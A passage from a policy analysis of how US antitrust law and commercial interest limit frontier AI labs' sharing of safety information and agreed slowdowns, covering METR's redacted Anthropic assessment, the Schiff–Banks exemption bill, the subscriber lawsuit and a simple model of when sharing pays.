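| Test results and lessons from incidents | Embarrassment, lost customers, lawsuits | Removing names; legal protection for voluntary reports |
| Security methods | Help to attackers | Sharing only with vetted people at other labs |
| Training methods that also improve capability | Help to rivals | Payment; waiting until the method is no longer new |

A network can limit embarrassment and keep out attackers by keeping its meetings confidential and vetting attendees. Confidentiality does little to protect a company from rivals who attend. Outsiders also struggle to judge security measures that companies keep secret, so companies' low scores on protecting model weights may reflect either discretion or weak defences.

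Trade-secret law doesn't forbid this sharing. American law protects a secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to guard it, but an owner can show it to a rival under a confidentiality agreement without losing that protection. Sharing is still risky in practice, because an engineer who has seen a rival's training method can't forget it, and the rival would struggle to prove that a later model drew on the method.

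### The evidence METR could not publish

Developers can have more than one reason to withhold the same information. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave METR access to internal data to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This is a safety question, because faster research leaves less time to find and fix dangers, but the answer also depends on how Anthropic builds its models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

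Under the agreed terms, Anthropic could remove anything not already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether any finding depended heavily on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't check METR's reasoning, which matters because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

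The arrangement still produced a judgement partly unfavourable to Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An auditor can thus read a lab's secrets and tell the public something useful about them. But another lab can't copy a practice from such a verdict, so this kind of access is better suited to checking a lab than to teaching its rivals.

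Anthropic's motive for the redactions is hard to determine, because a company would make the same ones to avoid speeding up other developers whether it feared a dangerous race or wanted to win. Antitrust law is a less likely explanation, because it restricts agreements between competitors, and publishing findings about one's own research isn't such an agreement.

### How American law would treat joint safety work

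*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, by Nicholas Felstead, a lawyer and AI policy fellow, examines the antitrust problem. The main American rule, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". A court must first decide whether the companies made an agreement. A lab that postpones a model on its own initiative has not made one, even if its rivals then do the same.

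OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious rival gets close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. This promise comes close to breaching competition law. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent. Felstead thinks a court might treat the whole arrangement as an agreement to restrict output.

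If there is an agreement, the court considers what kind it is. Agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output are normally unlawful in themselves (*per se*), whatever the companies' motives. If two labs agreed that one would sell only to businesses and the other only to consumers, they could not defend the agreement by showing that they had spent the savings on safety. Courts judge most other agreements by the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

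Antitrust law may not count safety as a benefit that can offset lost competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because price competition would lead to dangerous work. A contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts, suggests that this decision may prevent agencies from balancing safety against lost competition. Joint testing would be easier to defend than an agreed slowdown, because it can improve each lab's product without stopping the labs from competing.

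The table applies these rules to some likely forms of cooperation. The four kinds of pause come from a 2023 proposal by Alaga and Schuett, which Felstead analyses.

| Arrangement | Likely treatment | Main legal danger |
|---|---|---|
| Labs test one another's models | Rule of reason; probably lawful | A tester learns about a rival's release plans |
| Labs exchange accounts of incidents | Rule of reason; probably lawful | The talks stray into prices, customers or products |
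| Labs write common standards for release | Usually rule of reason | The standards shut out small rivals or commit labs to delays |
| Each lab decides alone whether to pause | No agreement; probably lawful | A plaintiff finds evidence of a private understanding |
| Labs sign a contract to pause if one model fails a test | High risk of being unlawful in itself | The contract restricts output |
| A shared auditor tells every lab to pause if one model fails | Uncertain | One lab's failure still stops the others' work |
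| A law requires labs to pause | Lawful | None under antitrust law |

A shared auditor could help because an outsider applying objective tests would give the labs fewer opportunities to collude. Courts have also been more lenient when an industry cannot offer its product without some restrictions, as when sports teams agree on the rules of the game. AI companies could similarly argue that their products need common safety rules, but they have sold models without an agreed pause, which weakens the comparison.

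Common release standards are the hardest to classify. A standard method for testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon leaves each lab free to decide when to release the model, while a joint promise not to release it until it passes is closer to an agreed delay. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* gives a realistic example involving an executive order that asks developers to give the government 30 days to review a new frontier model before release. Several labs might be willing to allow more time if their rivals did too, but fear of antitrust law would probably stop them from agreeing to do so.

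The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can all bring antitrust cases, but businesses and individuals bring most of them, and those who win can normally recover three times their actual damages. A lab could therefore be sued even if regulators are friendly.

### Four ways to reduce the legal risk

Felstead expects most joint safety work to survive a legal challenge, but cautious company lawyers may block it anyway, because an investigation would be expensive even if the company won. Felstead sets out four remedies, two of which would need new legislation.

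Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. Under this law, courts judge joint research by the rule of reason, and partners that notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss, so a venture that caused $10 million of harm would owe $10 million instead of $30 million. Joint work on tests would probably qualify already, but an agreement to pause would not, because the law excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product. Felstead suggests an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review. The law's main protection also requires a contract, which is too formal, according to Just Security, for researchers who need to warn a counterpart quickly.

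The other legislative option is an exemption for sharing information about AI risks, modelled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law lets companies exchange information about cyberattacks without antitrust liability. The precedent is encouraging but politically fragile. In June 2026 ArcaMax reported that a long-term renewal had stalled, partly because of objections to the federal cybersecurity agency.

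The antitrust agencies could act without Congress by issuing new guidelines. In December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Under those guidelines, the agencies generally presumed that joint research was lawful if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes for it. If there were only six frontier labs, a project among four would leave two outside and fail that test. Felstead therefore recommends a safe harbour specifically for AI safety.

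A lab can also ask the Justice Department to review a sharing plan in advance. The department may say that it doesn't intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't reveal its intentions. Even a favourable answer doesn't bind the department. Reviews often take months, and neither a review nor new guidelines would stop a private lawsuit.

Felstead discusses European law only briefly. The EU exempts some categories of joint research from its competition rules, and a 2023 regulation states that such research is most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills. Felstead does not settle whether frontier labs could use these exemptions. The EU's AI Act may make some agreements unnecessary, because it requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce the risks. An American exemption would solve only part of the problem for labs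 that operate in both the US and the EU.

### The proposed exemption

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that follows the cybersecurity precedent but goes further. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would allow companies to exchange information and help one another with serious AI risks, such as weapons development, stolen models and loss of human control. It would also let them agree to delay or limit a model's development or release. They would first have to notify the Justice Department in writing, but would not have to wait for its approval.

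Companies that relied on the exemption would have to prove that they acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. Those that received information would need internal controls to limit its use for other purposes. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop an arrangement that was likely to increase AI risks overall.

According to the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Senator Adam Schiff's office, price-fixing, market division and boycotts would remain illegal. However, the clause preserving those bans applies only to information sharing. When labs agree to delay models, the bill relies instead on the notice, the strict test of purpose and the threat of an injunction. It would also keep the notices secret, so the public might not learn why several labs had held back their models.

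The bill attracted industry support, including an endorsement from Google published by Senator Jim Banks's office (2026). But the politics changed on 12 September, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI companies to slow down together and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI welcomed cooperation but disagreed about the waiver. ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company didn't need to wait for an exemption. Claims Journal quotes Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, making the same point about the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google.

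Both positions could be right, because the labs can probably discuss tests and incidents under existing law, while a binding agreement to slow down would be much legally riskier.

On 15 September, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He argued that the regulations would protect established companies from new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Two Republican senators also criticized the idea that day, according to a blog post (Mark, 2026, *Smackdown for AI companies seeking 'antitrust exemption'*). The Trump administration later dismissed the companies' request as an attempt to protect their position (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Outside government, Hanley and Rao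 (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

The suspicion is reasonable, especially when an exemption is combined with regulation. If the leading labs only agreed to slow down, companies outside the agreement would have time to catch up. If new rules also made it expensive for those companies to compete, the leaders could slow down without losing their position. The suspicion is much less reasonable when the exemption covers only the exchange of safety information. Schiff and Banks made their bill harder to defend by including both an exemption and regulation.

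Most of the antitrust specialists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed out that industries have often used safety to justify standards that suppress competition.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They claimed that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. Their evidence included the other three companies' public support for Amodei's proposals. The subscribers will have to show that the companies made an agreement, not just that several executives expressed similar views. But even a weak case gives company lawyers a reason to discourage further talks between the companies. The Schiff–Banks bill would not have stopped the subscribers from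 suing, because its exemption is a defence that companies have to prove in court.

By then the senators had already tried to attach their exemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that they had secured a narrow version earlier in the year. Representative Bob Latta, a sponsor of the companion House bill, offered similar language for the defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives). Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December, and it was not publicly clear whether the final version would include the exemption. AIP's legislative tracker, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action on the separate Senate bill after its introduction.

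### Law or commercial interest?

An exemption changes a lab's decision only if the lab would share without the legal risk. In the earlier six-lab example, the owner of a practice gains 5(*e* − *r*) − *c* by sharing it, where each safer rival is worth *e* = 1 to the owner and the demonstration costs *c* = 3. Suppose the expected cost of legal trouble is 2.

| Loss of competitive edge, *r* | Gain from sharing with legal risk | Gain from sharing with an exemption |
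|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1 | +1 |
| 0.5 | −2.5 | −0.5 |

The exemption makes sharing worthwhile when the practice gives rivals little advantage. When *r* is 0.5, the lab does not share with or without it. Legal reform is therefore more likely to lead labs to share warnings and test methods than training methods that improve the product.

Without an antitrust exemption, labs have already exchanged jailbreaks through the Frontier Model Forum, tested one another's public models and published testing tools, which suggests that the law leaves them considerable room to share. Antitrust law also does little to explain why they withhold a good deal that they could publish on their own, such as the details of near misses and the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment.

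The best evidence that the law holds labs back concerns distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. American labs all want to stop Chinese companies from copying their models this way, and sharing details of suspicious accounts could protect each lab's revenue. Yet the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it. Because labs have a commercial reason to cooperate here, legal caution plausibly explains why they don't.

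This evidence is limited because the Forum's members would benefit from legal protection, and people who helped develop the proposal behind the bill wrote the Just Security article that describes the testimony. They acknowledge that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. But they report that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' concerns in private discussions. The Forum's caution is also hard to dismiss as an excuse, because it concerns a problem its members want to solve.

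The law probably restricts agreed slowdowns, and perhaps joint action against distillation, more than commercial interest does. Commercial interest is probably the bigger obstacle to sharing valuable training methods and embarrassing failures. A demonstration network mostly needs labs to show one another how they work, which is easier to defend legally than an agreement about when to release models. The network could reduce the remaining legal risk by having a lawyer approve each agenda, keeping sales staff out of the meetings and banning talk of prices and release dates. Each lab would then have to decide for itself whether to adopt what it had seen, even if that meant a delay.

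If Congress passes the exemption, the Forum's figures on what its members share would also help show how much the law had limited sharing. If warnings about distillation rose sharply but the rate at which members report their own failures did not change, that would suggest lawyers had been holding back only the warnings.
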